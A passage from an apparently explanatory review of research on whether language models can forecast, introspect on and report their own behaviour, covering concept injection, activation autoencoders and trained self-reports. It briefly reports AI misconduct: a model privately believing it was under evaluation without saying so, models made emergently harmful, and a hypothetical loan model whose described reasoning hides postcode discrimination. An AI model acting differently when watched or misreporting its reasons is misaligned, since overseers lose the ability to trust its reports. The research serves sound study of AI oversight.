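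The wording of the question may explain part of the bias. Asking what "you" would do seems to invite a statement of policy, such as "I would not", while asking about AI agents invites an estimate. Models might also know how often they would really do something and not admit it. Blandfort and Pawar therefore gave the small models lists of behaviours and asked only how many they would engage in, so that a model could answer without admitting to any particular one. The forecasts derived from these counts had no correlation with behaviour on four evaluations, which suggests that the models were not just hiding accurate knowledge, though the researchers accept that they can't fully rule this out.

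Stronger models were not clearly better at describing themselves. On the four evaluations suitable for the comparison, the correlation between their forecasts from a description and their behaviour was only 0.02 higher than for the smaller models. The uncertainty ranged from 0.12 lower to 0.17 higher, so a real improvement remains possible. Where the stronger models were better at forecasting their own behaviour, they were also better at forecasting that of AI agents in general.

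Blandfort and Pawar then tried to train four models to know themselves better. Training a model on how often it answered "yes" to various kinds of question made it better at predicting its pattern of answers on new kinds, but also changed that pattern. Llama changed the most, and its forecasts partly described its behaviour before training. Training can also make a model more typical, and so easier for anyone to predict. On demographic bias, the correlation between Llama's forecasts and its behaviour rose by 0.22, but the correlation also rose by 0.13 for forecasts from a method that never consulted Llama.

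They also repeated the training that Binder and colleagues had used. The table shows results before and after it.

| Model | Predicting one answer (% correct) | Forecasting its own rates from a description (correlation) | Forecasting its own rates from exact items (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.8 → 73.6 | 0.18 → 0.19 | 0.45 → 0.50 |
| Qwen3-30B | 34.2 → 70.2 | 0.13 → 0.20 | 0.23 → 0.24 |
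| Gemma 4 31B | 52.9 → 64.7 | 0.03 → −0.03 | 0.20 → 0.14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62.2 → 71.4 | 0.02 → 0.04 | 0.40 → 0.33 |

All four models got much better at predicting a single answer, but not at forecasting their tendencies. So a good score on the kind of test Binder and colleagues designed is not evidence that a model knows how it generally behaves.

### Explaining a decision and forecasting a rate

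These results seem to conflict with those of Mayne and colleagues, who found that a model's own explanations help observers predict its behaviour more than other models' explanations do, even when the other models are stronger. But the two tasks differ. In the explanation test, the model decides a case and explains its decision in the same reply, so the explanation can draw on the computation behind the decision. Observers then only have to predict the model's answer to a very similar case. In the forecasting test, the model has no decision to explain and must estimate how it behaves across a range of situations.

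Blandfort and Pawar offer a hypothesis that would reconcile the findings. While a model processes a prompt, its activations already contain information about the answer it will give, so it can learn to report that information. How often it behaves a certain way across hundreds of prompts results from its weights, and no single computation contains that frequency. Similarly, someone can know what they are about to order for lunch without knowing how often they order fish.

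The evidence only partly supports this. When models saw the exact items, they forecast their behaviour on each one and the researchers averaged the forecasts, so the models never had to estimate a general rate. They still had almost no advantage over outsiders. Llama also had no advantage in predicting its response to "Are you sure?", even though that is a prediction about a single case. Models have shown a clear advantage mainly in predicting simple features of a short answer they are about to give.

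The benefit of a model's own explanations may come from habits that shape both its decisions and its explanations, rather than from self-knowledge. In preliminary tests, Blandfort and Pawar asked models to predict how another, named model would do on exam questions. The predictions fitted the predicting model's own results (0.28) better than the named model's (0.21), as if the predicting model had attempted the questions itself. Information about a model can therefore affect its answers even when it is asked about another model.

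The tests also gave outsiders different information, since some in the forecasting test had the model's record and none in the explanation test did. To find out whether this matters, researchers could have one model explain its loan decisions and forecast its refusal rates, then compare its performance on both tasks with that of a nearly identical model and an analyst who has the first model's past decisions.

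The evidence so far is compatible with models having limited access to the answer they are about to give, but also with their explanations reflecting their habits without any such access. It doesn't support treating a model's forecast of its own behaviour as inside information. If the bank wants to know how often its model would give in to loan officers, it can ask how often AI systems in general would, and expect an answer that is about as accurate and less flattering. Measuring similar models would usually be better. Across the nine evaluations, the average behaviour of the other models correlated 0.53 with a model's own. But the correlation was −0.09 for breaking the airline's rules, where models differed most, so for behaviour like that the bank has to test its own model.

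## Can a model detect and report its own internal states?

Comparing a model with an outsider can show whether a self-report was worth asking for, but not whether the report is grounded in the model's activations. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) describes a test for this that Lindsey devised in 2025. In *concept injection*, a tester adds the internal pattern for a known concept to a model's activations to see whether the model reports it. Because the tester knows which concept was added, they can check whether the report is correct.

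### Planting a concept

To get the pattern for a word such as "dust", Lindsey gave a Claude model the prompt "Tell me about dust" and recorded its activations at one layer, just before it replied. Lindsey then subtracted the average activations for many other words, which removes whatever all such prompts have in common:

$$v_{\text{dust}} = h_{\text{dust}} - \bar{h}_{\text{other words}}.$$

In a new conversation, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into it and would do so on some trials. Lindsey then asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. From just before this question until the end of the reply, Lindsey added $\alpha v_{\text{dust}}$ to each activation vector $h$ at the chosen layer, where $\alpha$ is the strength of the injection.

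Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the replies. A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought, named the right concept, and reported the thought before mentioning the concept. Without the last condition, the tested model could have succeeded by inferring the injection from its own words. In one reply, for example, it denied detecting anything, compared its mental state to its "typical amphitheaters", and only then wrote that this was odd.

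Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, the most capable models in the experiment, did best, succeeding on about 20% of trials at the most effective layer and injection strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released models reported one. Models usually failed to report weaker injections, and with stronger ones the injected concept dominated the reply. After a strong injection of "dust", the model wrote about a faint speck of dust as if it could see one.

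An injection might make "yes" more likely, whatever the question. To test this, Lindsey injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answers with "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. The model might also claim to detect a thought because this lets it talk about the concept. Lindsey therefore told Opus 4.1 that it could write about any concept if it detected nothing. The model still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials.

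Other results suggest that detecting an injection is partly separate from knowing its content. Random patterns rarely had an effect, but at four times the usual strength they led Opus 4.1 to report an injection in 9 of 100 trials. Reversed concept patterns, which have no obvious meaning, worked about as well as real ones at twice the usual strength. In both cases, the words the model named followed no discernible pattern, so it may have correctly detected an injection and then made up its content.

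The results also depend on the question. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injections raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 replies suggested any awareness of the concept. An auditor who doesn't know what to ask about would therefore learn very little.

### Disowning a word

Lindsey's test with an out-of-place word is closer to something that could happen in ordinary use, because people can write part of a model's reply for it. Lindsey showed the model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and filled in a random word, such as "bread", as the model's answer. Lindsey then asked whether the model had meant to write that word, and it usually said the word was an accident.

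Opus 4.1 disowned the filled-in word less often when Lindsey had injected the pattern for "bread" while the model read the same sentence. A model could reach its verdict just by rereading the conversation, but that can't explain this difference, because the text was the same. Lindsey also injected an unrelated concept to check that the disturbance alone didn't cause the effect. Injecting "bread" after the filled-in word had no similar effect. The model's verdict therefore depended partly on its activations from before the word appeared, and is grounded to that extent.

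The injection worked best slightly over halfway through the model's layers, while models detected injected thoughts best about two-thirds of the way through. Lindsey concludes that models probably have several narrow mechanisms for such reports rather than one general ability. If so, a model's success on one kind of question is weak evidence that it will succeed on another.

### A signal that fades before the answer

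In Lindsey's main experiment, the injection continues while the model answers, so it could be affecting the answer directly. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) avoided this with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a fairly small open model. They injected a concept only while the model processed the first exchange of a conversation, which they had written in advance. They then stopped the injection and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought in its previous message. The text was the same with and without the injection, so any trace of the injection had to be in the stored keys and values.

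The researchers measured the probability that the next word would be "yes" instead of collecting replies. An injection raised that probability only from 0.2% to 0.3%, so a tester reading replies would almost always have seen "no". The researchers then added a document explaining how a transformer can draw on its earlier activations, and the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With this material, the probability of "yes" was 39.9% after an injection and 0.8% without one.

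They used the *logit lens* to look at earlier stages of the computation. It turns the activations at an intermediate layer into word probabilities as if that layer were the last. They had injected the concepts into layers 21 to 42 of the model's 64. A difference between runs with and without an injection appeared at about layer 48 and was largest around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" after an injection approached 100%. That probability then fell sharply over the last two or three layers, so the model's information about the injection mostly failed to reach its answer.

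Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that training may discourage models from claiming unusual abilities, or that such claims are rare in the text models learn from. They tested neither explanation, but they cite Macar and colleagues, who disabled the internal patterns for refusal in another model. This raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%, which fits the idea that training suppresses these reports.

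The activations also contained information about which of nine concepts the researchers had injected. The researchers asked the model to pick the concept from a numbered list, read its choice from the activations at a late layer, and calculated the *mutual information* between the injected concept $x$ and the choice $y$:

$$I = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}.$$

The mutual information between the injected concepts and the model's choices is zero if the two are unrelated, and about 3.17 bits if the choices are always right. The document raised it from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. The most favourable wording gave 1.66 bits, and with it the readout almost always identified "programming" but never "cats" or "bread".

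However, the yes-or-no answers were no better than chance with that wording. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept Lederman and Mahowald's objection that such readouts show only that the effects of an injection persist, not that the model recognises them.

### How much the wording matters

The researchers tried 24 combinations of background text and description of the injection. They scored each combination by averaging the share of injections the model detected and the share of ordinary runs in which it correctly answered "no". Guessing therefore scores 50%. The table gives the scores for an accurate description, including those for two larger models.

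| Model | No document | Document about introspection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50.1% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 88.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.2% | 37.9% |

The document that helped both Qwen models made Llama perform worse than chance. A tester who tried only one prompt could have reached opposite conclusions about these models.

The smaller Qwen model did just as well with an inaccurate description of the injection. It scored 84% when Pearson-Vogel and colleagues included the document and told the model that they had fine-tuned its weights, so it was evidently reporting an effect of the injection without identifying the cause. It also scored 84% when they asked only whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" and added meaningless filler text. A model can answer that question from the concept's direct influence, without detecting any interference.

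Control questions gave mixed results. Injections hardly changed answers to simple factual questions, and random patterns of equal strength had almost no effect. But injections shifted answers to confusing questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points, and in several conditions by more than they shifted answers about the injection. Some of the apparent detection could therefore come from injections changing answers the model is unsure of.

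### Detecting an injection or just something unusual

For introspection, Singh and colleagues require evidence that a model has privileged access to its state and represents that state as its own. They illustrate the second requirement with sentiment analysis. A model that classifies a film review as positive reads the answer from its activations, but this would not count as introspection. They compare an introspective model to a program that can use the values in its memory and also obtain descriptions of those values. They re-examined two kinds of experiment using these requirements.

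Ji-An and colleagues had a model predict labels calculated from its own activations. They sorted sentences such as "I told my baby I hated her when she cried" into two groups according to a feature of those activations. After seeing some sentences with their labels, the model labelled new ones more accurately than chance. But the labels also reflected what the sentences meant, including whether they described something unethical, so the model may have predicted them without access to its activations.

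Singh and colleagues removed this clue by scrambling the ethical labels before deriving the groups. The new groups still depended on the model's activations, but no longer on an obvious property of the text. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy dropped almost to the level of always choosing the more common label. In another version of the task, simple classifiers given only the words' initial vectors did at least as well as the model.

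They found the same problem in a test of whether models can report when a prompt contradicts their training, for example by claiming that Rome is the capital of France. The labels measured how strongly the activations favoured each answer. A classifier that saw only the vectors for "France" and "Rome", not the prompt, predicted the labels at least as well as the models did. On one measure it got 57% right, compared with 48% for Gemma 3 27B. This shows that the labels were predictable from the words, but it doesn't show that Gemma predicted them that way, because the classifier had far more examples to learn from.

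Concept injection avoids this problem because the text doesn't reveal the injection. But in Lindsey's design, a model can succeed either by detecting an injection or by merely detecting that something is unusual. To distinguish these cases, Singh and colleagues added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a particular concept.

Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had detected real injections with few false alarms on ordinary trials. But on the new trials, they often reported an injection when the only influence was a plain-text instruction. When the answer choices also included manipulation through the prompt, Llama performed near chance and mostly chose injection, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also failed this version of the test.

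These results show that a low false-alarm rate on ordinary trials can make a model's reports look more specific than they are. They are weaker evidence that models lack access to their activations. The models could have identified the new trials by rereading the prompt, which requires no introspection, but they failed, so the added option may have tested how well they follow a complicated question. Singh and colleagues conclude only that success in the original design doesn't establish introspection, and they accept that success in their own version wouldn't either.

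Lindsey had already tested whether models confuse injected concepts with text. While a model read a sentence, Lindsey injected an unrelated concept, then asked the model either to repeat the sentence or to name the word it was thinking about. All the models scored well above chance on both tasks. So they could tell the injected concept from the sentence, but Lindsey didn't ask them where the concept had come from. Singh and colleagues could not run their own test on Claude because outsiders can't alter its activations.

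### Replies and replications

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues reply that they claim only to show that a model can report an intervention on its activations and carry information about the injected concept, not that it does the kind of monitoring Singh and colleagues describe. They also dispute Singh and colleagues' finding that Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported an injection. In their own tests, the model scored between 79% and 94% with any of the background documents. No one has tested whether the signal in its middle layers would distinguish an injection from a manipulative prompt.

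In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (December 2026) reviewed a year of this research and repeated its experiments on a wide range of models. Shiller also tested how much of the evidence other explanations could account for, and examined how models' habit of denying that they have mental states affects their answers. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that factors other than introspection can explain much of what looks like it, which generally weakens the case that models introspect.

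The best candidates for introspection are models that only their developers can examine closely. Shiller argues that researchers with this access now have to show that their models differ from the open ones. This seems right, although results from other models don't refute Lindsey's. Running the manipulative-prompt trials on a recent Claude model would be a good start.

### Describing activations without asking the model

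If a model's answer can leave out information that its activations contain, researchers may do better to read the activations directly. To use a probe, they have to know in advance what to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that instead describes activations in ordinary English.

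A *natural language autoencoder* consists of two modified copies of the model. The *verbalizer* receives an activation vector in place of a word and writes a short description. The *reconstructor* reads only this description and tries to reproduce the vector. Training rewards the pair for making the reconstruction $\hat{h}$ close to the original $h$. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, give the usual measure of success, the fraction of variance explained:

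$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average vector. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always answering with the average scores 0. The autoencoders for three Claude models scored about 0.6 to 0.8.

Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. In some tests, the descriptions indicated that the model believed it was being evaluated, though it had not said so in its output. Early versions of the model also sometimes treated English-speaking users as if they were Russian. The descriptions helped researchers trace this to training examples in which someone had translated the prompts but not the replies.

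Researchers can also test a description by editing it. When Claude was writing a rhyming couplet, the verbalizer's description of its activations included a plan to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", used the reconstructor to turn the original and edited descriptions into vectors, and added the difference between the vectors to Claude's activations. Claude then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time.

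Šekrst and Geld object that a description can identify an activation without explaining what it does. The reconstructor needs only enough information to pick out the right vector, so a false description works if it reliably goes with that vector. Suppose a bank's model has one internal state when it declines applicants because of their postcode, and the verbalizer always describes that state as concern about debts. If the verbalizer uses that description for nothing else, the reconstructor can learn which vector it stands for. The description would then get an excellent score while giving an auditor the wrong reason for the rejections.

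Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that training does not explicitly reward faithfulness. The descriptions are readable partly because the researchers first trained the verbalizer on Claude's summaries of the preceding text, then penalised it for moving too far from that style. The style it learned for summarising text may therefore influence how it describes activations.

The editing tests answer part of the objection, since editing a description unconnected to the model's computation would be unlikely to change its behaviour in the expected way. But Šekrst and Geld point out that these tests don't confirm every detail of a description. A state that seems to represent a belief about being evaluated might instead represent artificial wording or the format of a benchmark, and many of the tests would give the same result either way. They report that Anthropic looks for themes across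 descriptions rather than relying on single claims, and checks findings with other methods. Using the descriptions as a source of hypotheses in this way is sensible, but an auditor who wants to know why a model made a particular decision still has to check them.

### Which contents a model can put into words

Concept injection and the autoencoders don't show how much of its processing a model can report. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) argues that Claude has a small set of internal representations available for reports and flexible reasoning, while much more of its processing is automatic and not available for either.

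Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a technique that finds, for each word in a model's vocabulary, an activation pattern that makes the model more likely to write that word later. The pattern can be active without the word ever appearing in the text. The paper calls the set of these patterns the *J-space*, after the Jacobian, a mathematical object that records how small changes in one set of numbers affect another. It reports that Claude can say what is in the J-space when asked what it is thinking about, but is less able to report other representations.

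Max (2026), in *别睡了，Anthropic今天凌晨发的东西，可能是AGI竞赛的分水岭*, describes an experiment in which researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. Before Claude answered, the most active pattern in its J-space was the one for "soccer". When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "rugby", Claude answered that it had been thinking of rugby. The J-space therefore affects what Claude reports and doesn't just record a choice made elsewhere.

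But this does not show that Claude recognised its own state. Lindsey gives the example of stimulating neurons that make a model write "love", then asking the model what it is thinking about. It could begin "I am thinking about" because the question calls for it, then add "love" because that word has become the most likely. In a better test, Claude must first decide whether someone has planted a thought, and only then name it. Max reports that Claude passed such a test when the researchers inserted "lightning" into the J-space, and when they inserted many other concepts.

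The J-space can also contain intermediate results. In one experiment, Claude had to work out $3^2 - 2$ while copying out an unrelated sentence about a painting. Claude wrote only the sentence, but the pattern for "nine" became active, followed a few layers later by the pattern for "seven". Claude can also partly control what the J-space contains. When researchers told it not to think about a concept, the concept was less active than when they told it to think about it, but more active than when they didn't mention it. Lindsey had earlier found much the same with words such as "aquariums".

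Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have experiences, although many readers took the work as a claim that Claude is conscious. *What Anthropic's J-space research means for the future of AI* (Bergmann, 2026) explains that Anthropic claims only an analogy with one theory of conscious thought.

The technique finds the J-space through patterns that lead to particular words, so a model's ability to report what is there is not surprising. It is more informative that the same patterns also take part in silent reasoning, while much of the model's other processing is harder to report. That would help explain why a model can give a correct intermediate result and still misdescribe the method that produced it. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, for example, "95" is a word the model is about to write, but the two parallel paths that lead to it have no everyday names. Those paths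 may fall outside the J-space, but this is a guess, since the J-space experiments above didn't examine them.

### From noticing a concept to describing a strategy

Even a perfect score on concept injection would leave most of a model's strategy undescribed. Detecting the concept "postcode" in its activations would not enable a bank's model to report how strongly the postcode counted, whether it raised or lowered the chance of a loan, or whether the decision would have been different without it. A concept can also be active without affecting the decision, as Darade and Thorat found when they probed for intermediate results.

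Lindsey's experiment with the word "bread" shows that a grounded report can come with an invented explanation. When the injection led Opus 4.1 to accept the word as intentional, the model also made up a reason why it had come to mind. It then recognised that the reason was strange and withdrew it. In another example, the reason was more plausible and the model gave it confidently. The model's claim to have meant the word depended on its activations, but its explanation did not describe their real cause, which was Lindsey's injection of the concept.

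The same caution applies to other details in these reports. Opus 4.1 described one injected concept as "overly intense" and standing out unnaturally. Lindsey could verify that the model had detected the injection and named the concept, but not that the rest of its description matched anything inside the model.

Training can greatly improve detection without producing general self-knowledge. In *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*, Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman trained a small open model to detect injected concepts with 100% accuracy and to name them with 84% accuracy. But learning to detect the concepts did little to help the model name them, and neither kind of training helped it much in controlling a concept in its activations.

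## Can a model report a strategy it learned in training, and be taught to report it better?

A tester who injects a concept into a model's activations knows what the model should report. Researchers can also know the correct report for a whole strategy if they train that strategy into the model. They choose a rule, fine-tune the model on decisions that follow the rule without stating it, and then ask the model in a new conversation how it decides.

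A bank could train a copy of its model on invented loan decisions that count long employment against the applicant, then ask the copy in a new conversation how it makes decisions. Hardly any lender penalizes long employment, so a copy that reported this rule would not be repeating what refusal letters usually contain. It also couldn't be rereading its own decisions, because the new conversation would contain none. The bank would still have to check that the copy had learned the rule, since a copy that hadn't would be right not to report it.

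### Rules and tendencies

Early results were poor. Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024), in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, fine-tuned GPT-3 to sort strings of five words by simple rules, such as whether a string contained the word "lizard". To rule out the possibility that the model was following a similar rule instead, they also used strings altered by misspellings, translations and other small changes. For ten kinds of rule, the model sorted more than 90% of both ordinary and altered strings correctly. But when they asked it to state the rule, none of its 200 answers were right. After further training on correct explanations, its accuracy at stating the rule was still 0% for seven of the ten kinds, and above 15% for only one.

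GPT-4 did much better, stating 72% of the rules it was best at applying. But it had learned these rules from labelled examples in the prompt, not in training, so anyone reading the examples could have worked out the rules in the same way.

Broad tendencies were easier for models to report than exact rules. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models to prefer gambles to smaller but certain rewards. According to Lindsey, these models then described their attitude to lotteries as "risk-seeking", although the training examples showed this tendency without describing it.

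Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated the experiment with a small open model and found that very little inside it has to change for it to describe itself correctly. They trained an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights added to a model whose own weights stay fixed. With the simplest kind of adapter, in a single layer, the model described itself correctly every time. It did the same when they instead added a single vector to its activations. For models trained to write insecure code, the two methods produced correct descriptions 85% and 87% of the time.

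Lindsey takes a similar result as a sign of introspection, because one internal change produces both the behaviour and the report. But a vector that makes a model favour risky options might also make it favour the word "risk", without the model representing anything about how it chooses. One of the questions was "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?", and the model had to answer in one word.

*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) found that GPT-4.1 models rated themselves as more harmful after training that made them harmful, and as less harmful after training that reversed it. The same doubt applies to this result, because a model that has learned to give nasty answers may also give them when asked about itself.

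### Preferences that nobody could guess

A one-word answer can be right for many reasons, so Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked models for numbers. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters. Each character chose between two options of the same kind, such as two flats for Macbeth, which differed in five attributes. For each character, the researchers drew five weights at random between −100 and 100, one for each attribute. They multiplied each attribute's score by its weight and added up the results, and the character chose the option with the higher total. Morris and colleagues fitted the same weighted sum to people's choices.

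Suppose Macbeth has the weights in this invented example, and each attribute's score runs from 0 (the lowest possible amount) to 1 (the highest).

| Attribute | Weight | Flat A | Flat B | Weight × score, A | Weight × score, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | −60 | 0.9 | 0.3 | −54 | −18 |
| Ceiling height | 80 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 16 | 56 |
| Natural light | 20 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 10 | 12 |
| Quiet | −40 | 0.8 | 0.5 | −32 | −20 |
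| Walkable streets | 50 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 20 | 15 |
| **Total** | | | | **−40** | **45** |

Macbeth takes Flat B, although most buyers would probably prefer the larger, quieter Flat A. The training data included 50 choices like this for each character, but not the weights.

Plunkett and colleagues then had to find out which weights the models had actually learned. They gave each model 50 new choices per character and analysed them with logistic regression, which in its usual form assumes that

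$$P(\text{choose A}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sum_i \beta_i (a_i - b_i)}},$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the two options' scores on attribute $i$. The method finds the values of $\beta_i$ that make the observed choices most likely, and these are the estimated weights. One choice reveals little, since a model that picks Flat B might like its high ceiling or its small size. But if the model keeps picking the smaller flat when the other attributes are about equal, the estimate for floor area comes out negative.

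To get the reported weights, the researchers showed the model a choice and asked how heavily it was weighting each attribute, but told it not to give its decision. They did this in ten separate conversations per character and averaged the replies. The table shows how closely various sets of weights correlated with the weights behind the fine-tuned models' choices.

| Weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
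|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the researchers | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Reported by the original model, without fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reported by the fine-tuned model | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reported after further training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The original models' reports show that common sense was almost no help in guessing the real weights. The fine-tuned models' reports were much better, but a correlation of 0.54 means they accounted for only about 29% of the variation in those weights. Part of the shortfall must come from noise, since 50 choices can't determine five weights exactly.

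For the further training, Plunkett and colleagues gave the models the correct weights for half the characters and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. The resulting correlations are not far below the 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found in one of their studies of people choosing homes, though those people got no such training.

Learning to write more convincingly can't explain the results, because it wouldn't give the models the random weights of a character left out of the report training. But the training may have helped the models express information they could already access. If a model under-reported negative weights, for example, learning to use the whole scale would raise the correlation without giving it any new access to its preferences. Training another copy on reports with the same format but shuffled weights would show how much of the gain came from better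 expression.

Report training also helped with preferences that the researchers had not instilled. When the models chose for 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean buying cereal, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This matters because a bank wants to know about the preferences its model already has. But the result is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, since common sense may guide both the choices and the reports, and another model might have guessed Jean Valjean's preferences just as well.

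Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. Training may have taught a model to describe Macbeth's tastes as a side effect of teaching it to choose as he would. Researchers have to examine the model's internals to find out whether its choices and reports come from the same source.

### Good choices come before accurate reports

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) did this in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* with open Qwen3 models of five sizes. They trained the models only on choices, never on reports, and tested them at several points in training, called *checkpoints*. The table gives results at two checkpoints for the largest model, with 32 billion parameters.

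| Correlation between | After 1,000 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| The weights behind its choices and the researchers' weights | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Its reported weights and the weights behind its choices | 0.25 | 0.83 |

At the first checkpoint, the model chose well enough that it appeared to have learned the task, but its reports were nearly useless. After that, its choices improved only a little, while its reports became accurate. So a model's skill at a task doesn't show that it can describe how it does the task.

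Letting the model reason before it reported seemed to help. In one run, its reports after reasoning stayed comparatively accurate even at stages when its direct reports were poor. Perhaps it could work through a few choices in writing and infer its preferences from them, but the researchers didn't test this.

The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters also learned to choose well, but their reports correlated negatively with their choices. A model that favoured low ceilings would tend to report that it favoured high ones. Common sense can't explain this, because random weights are as likely to agree with common sense as to contradict it. The reports must have depended on what the models had learned, even though they were reversed. Trusting them would therefore lead to worse predictions of the models' choices than ignoring them. Atkinson and colleagues don't know why the reports were reversed.

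### Where the model stores its preferences

Atkinson and colleagues then looked for the difference between the two checkpoints of the largest model. They removed the adapter's changes from one group of layers after another and noted when the choices and reports broke down. In the later checkpoint, the breakdown came five or six layers earlier, which suggests that the preferences had moved towards the start of the network.

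They suspect that the position matters because a model computes its layers in order. If the middle layers put preferences into words, a preference that first appears in a later layer could still influence the choice between A and B, but it would come too late for the middle layers to use.

To test this, they trained adapters on different sets of layers in the 14-billion-parameter model, which has 40 layers. When they trained all the layers, the model could not report its preferences accurately. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20, its reports were much better. Training only the later layers gave correlations near zero or below, so the smaller size of the adapter alone doesn't explain the improvement.

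Repeating the experiment with two of Google's Gemma 4 models gave partly similar results. Only the larger one combined good choices with accurate reports, and as in Qwen, its preferences appeared in earlier layers when its reports were accurate. But accurate reporting didn't lag behind good choices, which it had done in Qwen. In the other runs that produced good choices, the correlation between reports and choices never exceeded 0.3. Two developers could therefore train the same model on the same task and get equally good decisions but reports of very different accuracy.

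### Recognising an accurate reporter without reading its reports

If accurate reports draw on the same stored preferences as the choices, reporting and choosing should use the same parts of the model. To test this, Atkinson and colleagues trained two small adapters on the same choices for each of 32 new characters, one added to the earlier checkpoint and one to the later. The model chose well with either adapter, but its reports were accurate only with the one on the later checkpoint.

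They estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to the choices, and how much it contributed to the reports. This gives two lists of numbers, $c$ and $s$, which they compared by calculating

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{c \cdot s}{\lVert c \rVert\, \lVert s \rVert}.$$

A similarity of 1 means both tasks rely on the same parts in the same proportions, and 0 means the two patterns are unrelated. The average was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. The researchers also kept only the parts that mattered most for one task and measured how well the model did the other. Accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than inaccurate ones to recover the same share of the adapter's effect.

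The calculation doesn't use the meaning of a report, so in principle it would work on reports too long or obscure for a person to check. But it can't yet reliably judge a single model, because the scores of the two groups overlapped. Atkinson and colleagues treat a high score as evidence of accuracy but a low score as inconclusive.

All the accurate reporters also came from one checkpoint and all the inaccurate ones from the other, so some other difference between the checkpoints might explain the scores. To avoid this problem, the researchers compared 100 characters within the earlier checkpoint, which reported some characters' preferences much better than others'. Greater similarity still went with higher accuracy, but the correlation was only 0.20, and its uncertainty range extended almost to zero.

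### Teaching models to describe their own mechanisms

Attribute weights describe how a model's choices depend on its input. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) also trained models to describe what happens inside them, using interpretability experiments to supply the correct answers. In one task, a model had to predict how its output would change if researchers replaced some of its activations. In another, it had to predict how its answer to an exam question would change if they removed a hint. The researchers also trained each model to explain the other, so that they could compare a model's explanations of itself with another model's explanations of it. The table shows how often the explanations were exactly right.

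| Effect to explain | Qwen on itself | Llama on Qwen | Llama on itself | Qwen on Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing activations | 64.0% | 54.1% | 48.6% | 41.7% |
| Removing a hint | 62.7% | 14.6% | 18.2% | 33.1% |

Without training, the models correctly explained the effect of replacing activations at most 5% of the time. On the hint task, Qwen predicted that removing the hint would change its answer in only 0.4% of cases, though the researchers had chosen questions where it did so about half the time. Training raised Qwen's score on this task from 30.2% to 62.7%. Such training is useful for getting models to report the influences that planted-hint tests find missing from their written reasoning.

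Each model explained itself better than it explained the other, but Qwen explained the effect of hints on Llama better than Llama did.

A third task further weakens the case for privileged access. Models had to describe what kind of text an activation pattern responds to, and the score measured how well their descriptions predicted the pattern's activity. On Llama 3.1 8B's activations, the model itself scored 49.7 out of 100, its close relative Llama 3 8B scored 49.3, and Qwen scored 21.1. So the advantage came from similarity to the explained model, as in the grammar experiments by Song, Mahowald and Hu. The researchers also fed the pattern directly into the explaining model, so it didn't have to find anything inside itself, though a different model first had to learn to translate the pattern.

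Self-explanation still has the practical advantage of needing less training data. With 0.8% of the data, Llama reached 71% of its final score on these descriptions, while Qwen reached 35% of its final score, which was lower than Llama's. This could matter to a developer because correct labels are expensive.

Li and colleagues always scored explanations against the model as it was before explanation training, so they didn't test whether a model's explanations reflect changes that the training makes to its behavior.

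### Explanations that follow changed behavior

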